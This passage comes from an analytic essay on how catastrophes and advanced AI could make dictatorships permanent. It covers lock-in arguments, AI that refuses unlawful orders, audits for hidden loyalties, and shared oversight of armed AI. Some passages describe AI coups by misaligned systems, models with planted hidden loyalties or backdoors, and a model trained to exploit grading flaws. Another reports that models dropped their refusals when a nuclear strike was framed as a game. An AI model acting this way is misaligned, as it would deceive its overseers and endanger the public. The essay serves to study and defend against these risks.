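Disasters such as storms leave the state standing, but violent social revolutions destroy the old order completely. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way's *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) examines autocracies that came out of such revolutions since 1900, including those in Russia, China, Cuba and Iran. About 70 per cent of them lasted 30 years or more, compared with about 20 per cent of other autocracies.

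They attribute this to the effects of violence. Revolutionaries attack powerful interests at home and abroad, which fight back. If the new regime survives the resulting war, its leaders have learned to stick together, its army has developed alongside the ruling party and is unlikely to stage a coup, and the landowners, clergy or officers of the old regime who might have led an opposition are dead or in exile.

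Regimes that lose their early wars fall quickly. Hungary's Soviet republic of 1919 lasted 133 days, and the Khmer Rouge held Cambodia for less than four years before Vietnam invaded. There are also only about 20 cases, so a few different outcomes would change the percentages considerably.

A catastrophe could destroy independent institutions as thoroughly as a revolution does, but it might not produce the other ingredient of lasting rule, a united group that had fought its way to power. An accidental nuclear war, for example, might leave power with a dozen frightened officials who blamed one another for the war, and they would be easier to overthrow than the Chinese Communist Party was in 1950.

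A global catastrophe might therefore concentrate power in several ways seen in past cases, and AI would help with some more than others.

### A victor without rivals

A war could leave one great power intact and the others in ruins. The nearest precedent is the American position after 1945. The United States alone had nuclear weapons for four years, but it never came close to ruling the world. It had few bombs, the Soviet army was enormous, and American soldiers wanted to go home. The American armed forces shrank from 12 million people to under 2 million in about two years.

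Holding conquered territory takes a lot of people. James Quinlivan of RAND estimated in 1995 that controlling a hostile population can require 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, controlling a world of 8 billion would take 160 million, several times as many as in all the world's armies combined.

AI could contribute here mainly by reducing that number. Drones could replace soldiers who would want to go home, and software could watch a city that once needed a division. Martin describes a scenario in which advanced AI favours totalitarian systems over democratic ones and so allows a dictatorship to conquer the world. But nobody has shown that AI saves much labour in an occupation. Even with their surveillance platform, the authorities in Xinjiang used about 15 visiting officials for every 1,000 Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, not counting police. The victor's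 own cities and chip factories would also have to survive the war, which is unlikely if its rivals had nuclear weapons.

### Emergency powers that nobody returns

This is the route Germany took, and a catastrophe would make it easier to follow because the people who should end the emergency might be dead. Under the American constitution, only an election can fill an empty seat in the House of Representatives. After an attack on Washington, a few dozen survivors could make up the whole House for weeks or months, and they could be voting on the widest powers a president had ever asked for. Britain's yearly votes worked because Parliament could still meet, even after a bomb destroyed the Commons chamber in 1941.

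AI affects how emergency powers end more than how they begin. A government can justify these powers for as long as the danger lasts, and some dangers from AI would have no obvious end, unlike the war with Germany, which ended with its defeat in 1945. Someone could use a stolen model to design a virus at any time, and an official who declares that threat over will be blamed if it isn't.

Tools built under an emergency law can also outlast it. When Britain abolished identity cards, people could throw them away. But if a police force merged a country's bank, travel and medical records and trained a model on them, it would still have the model after the legislature ended the emergency, unless someone with access made sure every copy was deleted.

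### Surveillance to prevent a repeat

If a small group caused the catastrophe, the survivors would want to prevent another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the reasoning in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

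Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly by luck, since making them takes rare materials and a large industry. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one in a kitchen from sand, glass and metal. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion, and no police force could catch all of them after the fact.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes planned in private, no authority can settle the worst problems between states, and people's motives vary enough that somebody will always want to do harm. Leaving it would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates such policing with a world where everyone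 wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He does not recommend building this system, and warns that it would be a ready-made tool for a tyrant.

With AI, a government no longer needs to employ enough people to listen to everyone. People speak about 16,000 words a day. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, a model could process everything 8 billion people say for about $6 billion a year. That is well under 1 per cent of world military spending, though it excludes the cost of microphones, transcription and officers.

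The political objections are stronger. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, argues that exaggerated fears of disaster could become the excuse for a world government, which might be more dangerous than the disasters it was meant to prevent. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises his view that fascism and communism persuaded people of a grave danger that only great sacrifice could avert. 80,000 Hours partly disagrees with Caplan. It thinks more global unity could help with catastrophic risks, and it is unsure whether the safety that surveillance brings is worth the danger to political freedom.

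Watching everyone is also probably not the best way to stop a few people. Governments limit the risk of nuclear terrorism mainly by guarding uranium and plutonium. Similar checks on the firms that make synthetic DNA would affect thousands of laboratories rather than billions of people. These checks would fail only for a weapon that needs no unusual ingredient, and nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible. Universal surveillance also does nothing to restrain the people who run it, and so far it is governments that have built the weapons able to kill millions.

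Bostrom is right that intrusive policing might be the lesser evil if a "black ball" (a technology that destroys civilisation by default) exists and no narrower measure would stop it. Nobody has shown that either condition holds. But after a catastrophe that killed a billion people, few voters would insist on proof, and such a catastrophe seems the most likely reason a free country would willingly accept total surveillance.

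### Whoever keeps working weapons and computers

A collapse could also leave no government in charge, so that power falls to whoever can still use force. The Bolsheviks took Petrograd in November 1917 with a fairly small number of armed men, because the war had worn out the state. But a collapse does not always produce a new ruler. After Somalia's government fell in 1991, rival militias fought over the capital for years and none could take the whole country.

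Collapse has sometimes helped ordinary people. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and in much of western Europe the survivors could demand higher wages because labour had become scarce. Scarcity did not always help workers, and landlords in eastern Europe tied peasants more tightly to the land over the following centuries. AI could take away the advantage that scarce labour gives survivors, because a general who controlled a surviving data centre and some automated factories would have less need to bargain with them.

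The computers would wear out, however. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, faults in the chips and their memory caused some 220 interruptions in 54 days, equivalent to about nine faults a year for every 100 chips. If each fault had destroyed a chip and nobody could make new ones, half would be gone in seven years and nine-tenths in about 24. Many of the faults were repairable, and a ruler could keep spares, so the real decline would be slower. But the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, that depend on suppliers on several continents. A ruler who won power with AI after a collapse would have to rebuild much of the industrial world to keep the machines running for generations.

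### Defeat, and the problem of scale

War has ended dictatorships as well as created them. The Allies repealed the Enabling Act on 20 September 1945, in the first law they made for occupied Germany, and Japan's military government ended the same year. Much smaller defeats have also brought down dictatorships. The Greek junta fell in 1974 after its intervention in Cyprus, and Argentina's generals gave up power after losing the Falklands War in 1982. A ruler who causes a catastrophe, or fails to prevent one, may be forced out by angry survivors despite holding emergency powers.

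None of these events was close in size to a global catastrophe. The Second World War, the worst of them, killed about 3 per cent of the world's population. The storms that Rahman and colleagues studied killed a tiny fraction of that, and it would be rash to assume that their result holds for a disaster a thousand times larger.

In all these cases, there were also other countries that could intervene or help. Foreign armies removed Hitler, foreign money helped rebuild Germany, and other countries could send food to an island after a storm. Caplan thinks news of better conditions abroad helped loosen totalitarian rule. A catastrophe that ruined every major state at once would help a surviving dictator by leaving nobody to invade, lend money or set an example, but it would also cut off the dictator's supply of foreign chips, fuel and spare parts.

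## The argument that AI could make a regime permanent

Hitler's "thousand-year" Reich lasted 12 years, and Soviet rule lasted 74. Some researchers think advanced AI could let a regime last for millions of years by removing everything that has brought regimes down.

### What has ended dictatorships

Dictatorships have ended through foreign invasion, popular revolt, splits in the elite, the death of a leader and a loss of belief among the people in charge. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, in 197 countries and colonies between 1789 and 2016. The most common endings were coups and changes directed by the rulers themselves, such as replacing a monarchy with a republic. Very few ended with a leader's natural death.

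Bryan Caplan gives the deaths of leaders a much larger role. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argues that the Nazis faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because they lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure even while millions starved. Their successors changed course. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control.

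Caplan's account is compatible with the count, because a leader's death seldom ends a regime at once but can bring in a successor who transforms it years later. The count records that later change as a reform or a collapse.

Ageing still seems to have little effect on how long most dictators rule. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power some other way first. But Stalin and Mao had dealt with the other threats to their rule. If AI protected more rulers from coups and revolts, old age would become a much more important limit on their power.

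Caplan thinks contact with freer countries did the most to change the successors' beliefs. Senior officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can shield its future leaders by closing its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it then falls behind until other states can remove it at little risk. Better surveillance of the public does not solve this problem, because the danger is a secret sceptic who rises through the party. A totalitarian world government would not have the problem, because there would be no freer countries for its officials to envy or fear.

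### How small the yearly risk would have to be

Levitsky and Way's survival figures, spread evenly over 30 years, imply that autocracies born in social revolutions have about a 1.2 per cent chance of falling each year, compared with about 5.2 per cent for other autocracies. A dictatorship with a yearly risk of 2 per cent is therefore fairly durable.

If a regime's yearly risk is *r*, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times.

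| Yearly risk of falling | Time it has an even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | 13 years | Practically none |
| 2% | 34 years | 1 in 600 million |
| 1.2% | 57 years | 1 in 175,000 |
| 0.07% | 1,000 years | 1 in 2 |
| 0.00007% | 1 million years | More than 99.9% |

From 2 per cent, the risk would have to fall about 29-fold to give the regime an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, and about 29,000-fold for a million years.

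The real risk of a regime breaking down also varies over time. According to Djuve and colleagues, about 20 per cent of regimes broke down in 1848, a year of revolutions, compared with 1 to 5 per cent a year between 1880 and the First World War. These figures overstate how often rulers fall, because the researchers count any large change in how a country chooses its leaders as a breakdown. For example, they divide the Shah of Iran's reign into two regimes because of the coup of 1953. But the jump in 1848 shows that a regime can look safe for decades and then face a wave of revolutions that topples its neighbours too.

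To last a million years, a regime would need to reduce every cause of collapse almost to zero, including some that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose that invasion, revolt, elite splits, succession and changing beliefs each contribute 0.4 percentage points to a yearly risk of 2 per cent. A ruler who eliminated four of them would still have only an even chance of lasting 173 years.

### Storing a regime's goals and obeying them

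*AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that AI could make a regime permanent. They argue that an institution run by AI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but say little about how likely this is.

The argument depends on three large assumptions, none of which holds in late 2026: that AGI exists, that its builders have solved the alignment problem (meaning they can make it reliably pursue the goals they intend), and that the institution has no serious economic or military rival.

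The institution would first have to preserve its goals without error. Computers can do this by keeping several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of damage between checks. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 1 in 3,400. With five it is about 1 in 100,000, and with nine about 1 in 80 million. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. The institution would therefore keep copies in many parts of the world, so that no single fire or earthquake could destroy them all.

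People can preserve a text and still disagree about what it means. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that the constitution's guarantee of equal protection allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 that the same words forbade segregated schools. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest also storing an AI, which the founders would train on their views until it could judge cases they had never considered. The institution could start a fresh copy whenever it faced a hard question.

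AI officials would then have to pursue those goals faithfully. Human officials also want money, status and safety, which is partly why they sometimes refuse orders or join coups. An institution could test an AI in thousands of simulated crises, and perhaps read its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would need to solve only an easier version of the alignment problem, because human-level AI would be enough and an institution without rivals could accept slow and expensive methods of control.

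That version may be easier, but it still requires more than good behaviour in tests. For the institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk of disloyalty bringing it down could be no more than about one in 1.4 million each year, even if nothing else threatened it.

### Stopping drift and suppressing rivals

An AI that was loyal at first might not stay that way, because it would have to keep learning about a changing world, and what it learned could alter its goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose frequently resetting most systems to a state that the institution has already tested. Systems that needed a long memory would work under supervisors that had learned less and so had less chance to change. For important decisions, the institution could brief several fresh copies of the original AI in different ways and compare their answers.

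Comparing copies of an AI works well against random changes but less well against a shared weakness, since an argument that misleads one copy may mislead them all. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that some information might cause this problem, and suggest that the institution could redesign its AI or keep it away from such information. A very cautious institution could ban philosophy and stop all technological progress, so that its AI would rarely face a new question.

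They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to, but they acknowledge that they cannot identify and rule out every possible source.

The institution would also have to survive disasters and enemies. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that a natural disaster will destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a regime threatened by nothing else would have an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years. An AI institution could probably last longer, because large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sunlight crops need, and AI could run on nuclear power.

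The institution would use loyal AI against human enemies, rather than relying on people who could mutiny or strike. If necessary, it could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world economy produces. A hundredfold fall in price would cut the cost to $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade.

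They doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space. They are less sure about computer security, since a single hack might do far more damage if one institution ran everything.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing. They see at least a 20 per cent chance that a society could last a trillion years. The same methods could protect an institution that people wanted to keep, such as one that guaranteed basic rights but let voters change everything else.

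The argument is strong on storing information, but its case for permanently loyal AI is mostly a list of promising methods that nobody has tried for even a decade. It also assumes that the institution has no rivals, which rules out foreign competition, one of the main causes of past collapses.

### MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity"

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He is replying to the view that the effects of any action today will eventually fade unless the action causes or prevents human extinction.

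Some of MacAskill's mechanisms would give rulers more control over the future. Leaders might live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies. He imagines a Stalin who could copy his own mind, so that every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was Stalin. Rulers might also design the minds of the next generation. Citizens designed to love their leader would never rebel, so the regime would not need to spy on them. People might even alter their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could choose to remain certain of his beliefs whatever the evidence.

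Other mechanisms would remove sources of disruption. Once people had invented nearly everything that can be invented, no new technology would upset the existing order. A world government would have no foreign enemies. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several powers could each keep their territory for ever. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space, where whoever reached a star system first might be able to keep it.

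A ruler would not need all this at the start. A world government could secure its power for ten years, then use that time to secure the next twenty, then forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues also point out that a regime could become more stable gradually.

A government that survived seven periods, the first lasting ten years and each later one twice as long as the one before, would have lasted 1,270 years. If it had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, it would have a 48 per cent chance of lasting that long. A regime with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade would have about one chance in 650,000. If the first government's risk of failure also halved with each period, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, its overall chance of surviving would never fall below about 81 per cent.

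The argument depends on whether each period of safety lets a ruler secure a longer one. Stalin had more than twenty years of nearly unchallenged power and still could not control what his successors did. AI might change that by letting a ruler leave his police and army to a machine instead of a human successor.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. A ruler would get the tools for lock-in quickly, but would also face new weapons and ideas much faster. If threats to the regime also sped up tenfold, a 2 per cent yearly risk of losing power would rise to about 18 per cent, and the ruler would have an even chance of losing it within three and a half years. Finnveden and colleagues think this danger would push leaders to entrench themselves, because even keeping power for a normal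 lifetime would require an unusually stable society.

MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the long-run future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes differ. His estimate covers both good and bad turning points, so it is not a one-in-three chance of dictatorship.

### Decay and competition

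The economist Robin Hanson does not think immortality would produce stable values or a world ruler. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person but their values still change, and that software decays even though people can copy it perfectly. Immortal beings could also compete for ever. MacAskill's argument therefore requires one power to take over, and Hanson doubts the usual account of how that would happen, in which a single AI rapidly becomes far more capable than everyone else.

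Finnveden and colleagues agree that immortality is not enough, so they add resets, tests and supervision. Their methods may work for an institution that controls the whole world. Software decays largely because the computers and other programs around it keep changing, and a world government could stop those changes. A government with rivals would have to keep improving its AI, and each improvement could shift the AI's goals. Caplan described a similar dilemma, in which a closed regime protects its ideology but falls behind.

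Supporters of the argument also see competition as its main problem. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky writes that technology could remove sources of change such as ageing, generational turnover, natural events and the difficulty of controlling a large society. He is much less sure that it could stop societies from attacking one another.

Karnofsky suggests several ways competition might still end. The first country to automate research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology. The great powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or defence could become so easy that nobody attacks. But continued competition might also lead to a predictable future, in which the most aggressive and hard-working beings gradually take over. He calls his treatment of the subject under-developed and says he is far from confident in it.

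He also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because an open society could close in any year, while a closed one might never reopen. With a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of lock-in, an open world would have an even chance of closing within about 700 years. But this argument works only if closed societies almost never reopen. If they reopened at a rate of 1 per cent a year, the world would be closed only about 9 per cent of the time in the long run.

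A single country could entrench a regime without ruling the world, especially if nuclear weapons protected it from invasion. Its future leaders could still see that people lived better elsewhere, unless its rivals were just as oppressive. Caplan thinks a world like that of Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian states fight an endless war, would be more stable than the twentieth century was, because no ruling party would have a happier country to compare with its own.

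Other countries might not try hard to bring down an entrenched regime. The researcher David Althaus points out that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea do to some extent now. Democracies might also decide that intervening is too costly or dangerous.

### Disobedient AI and rulers who change their minds

An AI powerful enough to keep a dictator in office could also remove the dictator. If the alignment problem remained unsolved, a ruler who replaced the army with machines would risk a coup by AI instead of one by generals. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their argument fails in that case, but they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, which would be no better for the population and might be just as permanent.

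If a ruler's engineers can still change the AI's goals, whoever controls the engineers can change the regime. If nobody can change the goals, the ruler cannot correct any mistakes made in setting them. A dictator who wants to live for centuries might prefer to keep the power to make corrections, but future opponents could then try to seize that power.

Rulers might also choose to loosen their control. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator could reflect and later give up power, but doubts that many would. Moral progress often depends on open debate, and a dictator never has to hear an opposing view. MacAskill also thinks people who seize such power are more likely than others to be narcissistic or sadistic.

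History partly supports him. Khrushchev, Deng and Gorbachev all loosened regimes that someone else had built, while Stalin and Mao never gave up power. A ruler who lived for a thousand years would have more time to reconsider, but no successor to try something else.

Scott Alexander is more hopeful in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He argues that a completely secure dictator in a very rich world would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and that most people are not that sadistic. A mild dictatorship could still be just as permanent as a cruel one. Alexander also expects most people to end up living in space, too far away for a dictator to control, because nothing travels faster than light. Distance would not protect them if their ships carried AI loyal to the regime, and Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to stop anyone from leaving without permission.

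Althaus worries more about fanatics than about selfish rulers. Many fanatical ideologies forbid doubt and treat critics as evil, so a believer might order an AI to reshape the world to fit the ideology instead of asking whether it is true.

### What the estimates measure

In 2008 Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He added on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

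Caplan was writing long before today's AI, and his estimate depends mostly on whether the world unites. His figure is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall estimate would imply about a 20 per cent chance of a single world state.

In 2024, 80,000 Hours made a rough estimate that the chance of indefinite entrenchment over about the next century is about 0.3 per cent. It multiplied a 25 per cent chance that technology makes such entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds.

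Caplan's 5 per cent allows ten centuries for the regime to appear, ten times as long as this estimate does. Spread evenly, his figure is about 0.5 per cent per century, so the two roughly agree. Their agreement is not strong evidence, because nobody has data on the most important steps. The 80,000 Hours article now gives a figure roughly a hundred times higher than the one Althaus quotes from it, which was about 1 in 30,000.

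Althaus thinks there may be a more than 1 per cent chance of a broader outcome, in which a totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a significant part of the universe and causes enormous suffering indefinitely. Control of the whole world seems much less likely to him. Alexander's figure of 30 per cent covers every way humanity could permanently lose much of its potential if the first AIs too powerful to stop do not wipe it out. That includes AI with partly wrong goals and nuclear war as well as an abhorrent regime, so the figure can't be used as an estimate of the chance of dictatorship.

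*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a newer survey of AI experts by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the nearer future. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. These authoritarian governments might fall within a decade, so the forecast is almost no evidence about permanence. But it suggests that an attempt to entrench a regime might begin in a country that is now a democracy.

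The estimates for the next century seem reasonable, though the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. A regime that lasts a few centuries is much more likely than one that lasts a million years, because it could survive with imperfect AI and some remaining rivals. 80,000 Hours set its figure low partly because it expects people to resist any attempt at permanent rule. The risk would be higher if people took the low figure as a reason not to resist.

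## Institutions proposed to prevent entrenchment

Much of the resistance that has stopped rulers came from people doing ordinary jobs, such as the general in Seoul who kept his troops out of the parliament chamber. If AI takes over those jobs, a country will need other ways to resist. Six proposals are meant to provide them by changing what government AI will do, who can use it and how long anyone's authority over it lasts. A country would have to adopt them early, because a ruler who already commands an automated police force has little reason to accept them.

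### Government AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents working for a government should obey their superiors only within the law. An agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. It would have to pass a test of whether it follows the law before an agency could use it for policing or running a prison. Such agents would make it harder for a leader to concentrate power, because they could refuse illegal orders, as human officials can.

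Human officials obey the law partly because they can go to prison or lose a lawsuit. If a prison warden in the United States forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant civil rights law applies only to a "person" and the state may have immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose placing legal duties on the AI without giving it a person's rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies this as their central innovation in *The Law-Following AI Framework*.

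In a crisis, someone has to decide what the law requires, and every option has drawbacks. An AI system that relied on its own reading might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it everywhere at once. A president can issue interpretations that bind the whole executive branch, so if the AI had to accept them, an aspiring dictator would need only a compliant lawyer. Letting the AI reject them might intrude on the president's constitutional authority, a question that O'Keefe and colleagues leave open.

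The AI could instead predict how a court would rule, ignoring the possibility of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind a government never come before a court. A single judge whose ruling changed the behaviour of every government AI would also hold a dangerous amount of power, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

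Forethought sees a danger in giving any body the final word. An army of machines trained to defer to a supreme court would obey it even if it declared itself the legislature and the executive too, whereas today's army would ignore such an announcement. Forethought thinks a more promising approach is to have the AI predict what the judges would say if they were of sound mind and acting in good faith, though it admits that this is harder to define.

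Many of the most dangerous orders, like President Yoon's order to drag lawmakers out of their chamber, are easy to judge. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, suggests that military AI could stay out of unclear cases and leave them to human soldiers. That works only while an army still has enough human soldiers.

A more serious weakness is that rulers can change the law. German courts accepted the Enabling Act, so an AI system trained to predict their rulings would have carried out the decrees of Hitler's cabinet from March 1933. Law-following AI would therefore offer more protection against a sudden coup than against an elected leader who removes the limits on power one statute at a time.

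Requiring AI to obey the law strictly also has drawbacks. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Developers would also have to choose whether the AI reads a statute literally or according to its purpose, and the AI would apply that choice millions of times. Limiting the requirement to core parts of constitutional and criminal law would avoid many of these problems.

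AI is already good at legal reasoning. In 2022 GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams, and by spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 had earned several A+ grades. An exam shows that a model can recognise an unlawful order, but not that it will refuse one. In the simulated nuclear crises, several models stopped refusing to strike once the strike was presented as a move in a game.

Company policies have gone further than laws here. OpenAI's published rules prohibit its models from breaking the law. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also requires it to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, much as a soldier or official might. A government's own version of a model would matter most in a coup, but the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it.

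### Audits for hidden loyalties

An AI system could pass every test of lawfulness and still secretly serve the person who built it. Forethought recommends that independent auditors check for secret loyalties before a government uses the system. The auditors should have access to the model's internal workings, training data, training code and the code's change history. Different teams should control different stages of development. Each finished model should have a digital fingerprint, stored in several places, so that anyone can check for later changes. Autonomous weapons should also have a human-controlled off switch that does not run through the AI. Audits would mainly protect against a coup by an insider, such as the head of an AI company.

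The auditors may be less capable than the people they are checking. A company with a large lead would know more than anyone else about how to hide a loyalty in a model, and if the auditors relied on that company's AI, that AI might have a hidden loyalty too. Forethought proposes giving auditors the same AI research tools as the company's own staff, along with the training records, because the insertion of a loyalty is harder to hide there than in the model's behaviour. Several audits would also be more likely to find a hidden loyalty than a single audit. If each had an even chance of finding it, three would all miss it one time in eight, provided they did not share blind spots.

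An experiment at Anthropic gives some support to the emphasis on access. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. The hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the software that grades models during training, which is very different from loyalty to a plotter who has spent months preparing for the audit.

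Since 2025, Anthropic has tested new models for hidden goals before releasing them. California's law on the most advanced AI, passed that year, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers, but does not require models to be audited for loyalty. In May 2026, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter were still asking in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* how Congress could be confident that the AI a government buys contains no backdoor.

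### Sharing the strongest models

A legislature that has to check an AI-equipped government needs comparable tools. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to strengthen the American executive more than Congress or the courts, because the executive has more tasks for AI to do and can act as one body. Government AI could also act faster than a judge can issue an order to stop it. And it would keep secrets well, whereas people spoke up about the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could make such AI comply with court orders automatically, or report abuses to Congress.

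Forethought wants several independent groups to have access to the strongest models, including legislators from all major parties. How widely to share a model depends on what it can do.

| What the AI can do | Who should have access | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design weapons | Few people, under the oversight of several government bodies | Wide sharing would spread the weapons |
| Break into computers | First the people who protect critical systems, then others | Defenders need time to repair flaws |
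| Carry out AI research | Staff from several teams, and auditors | Nobody should be able to hide a loyalty that others cannot find |
| Plan and persuade | The public where possible, otherwise all parties, auditors and some foreign governments | One group should not have a large political advantage |

Giving more people access to an AI model increases the number of people a spy could bribe or a terrorist could rob. Forethought responds that the danger of a coup falls sharply when access expands from one group to several that watch each other, well before it reaches the public. If even that seems too risky, outsiders can read a log of how the government used the model without having access to the model itself.

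Forethought proposes that armed forces buy AI from several companies, which would make a government safer from a disloyal company. But as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed, it would also let the government replace a company that refuses to help it abuse its power, unless all suppliers must impose the same limits.

Using several AI suppliers is already common practice, as on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. Access to AI across the branches of government is less secure. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the American government for a dollar, but the deal was made through the General Services Administration, which is part of the executive. A president could therefore have cut off access for the legislators and judges who were supposed to check him. It is not known whether lawmakers with better AI would stop an abuse.

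### Several approvals before armed AI acts at home

Some coups have needed only a few battalions, and Forethought suggests two ways to stop any one person from commanding a military AI force of that size. One is to keep the ordinary chain of command, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines, so that a general could move a large force only by persuading many people. The other is to let machines act in large groups but require several senior officials to approve their orders, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court that could veto them. More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any human insurrection.

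These rules would block a self-coup like Yoon's. They could also lead to deaths if terrorists attacked and the people who had to approve a response could not agree. But governments rarely need armed machines at home within minutes, and the suggested ban would still let them fight a foreign invasion or hostile AI.

Requiring several people to approve an order adds little protection if the leader can appoint or dismiss them. Some of the approvers would have to be people the leader cannot remove, such as a judge and a legislator chosen by the opposition, and the machines would have to be unable to act without their approval.

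The nearest working precedent for shared control is the crew of an American nuclear missile, where two officers must act together to launch. It shows that engineers can build shared control into a weapon and that a military will accept it for decades. But it restrains only the crew, not the president, who can order a launch alone. The president can also decide alone to send troops into American cities under the Insurrection Act.

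In November 2022, San Francisco's legislators voted to let police robots use deadly force in extreme situations if one of a few senior officers approved. They reversed the decision a week later after protests. At the national level, O'Keefe and colleagues still listed the rules for military AI on American soil as an open question in May 2026.

### Powers that expire unless a large majority renews them

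South Africa's constitution contains a version of this proposal for emergencies in general. According to the text published by Acts Online, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all 400 members, or 201 votes, and every later one needs 60 per cent, or 240. The same clause, as reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *Bill of Rights*, also provides for a public debate before each vote and review by the courts.

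South Africa's rule requires the government to win a parliamentary vote to extend a state of emergency, with a larger majority for later extensions. In the United States, by contrast, the president can renew an emergency alone. Applied to AI, the South African rule would stop a temporary surveillance system from becoming permanent simply because nobody acted to end it.

However, governments have found ways round expiry dates. In *Permanent Emergency*, Johnson describes how France declared a 12-day emergency after the 2015 terrorist attacks. The emergency lasted two years, and just before it ended, parliament made several of its powers permanent in ordinary law. Israel has renewed its emergency regularly since 1948. Johnson concludes that expiry clauses need strong legislative oversight and judicial review to work.

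South Africa's government avoided the clause during the Covid pandemic by declaring a national disaster under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend the measures month by month. They lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. A clause on AI would therefore have to name the powers it limits, such as merging citizens' records or flying armed police drones, and apply no matter which law a government invoked.

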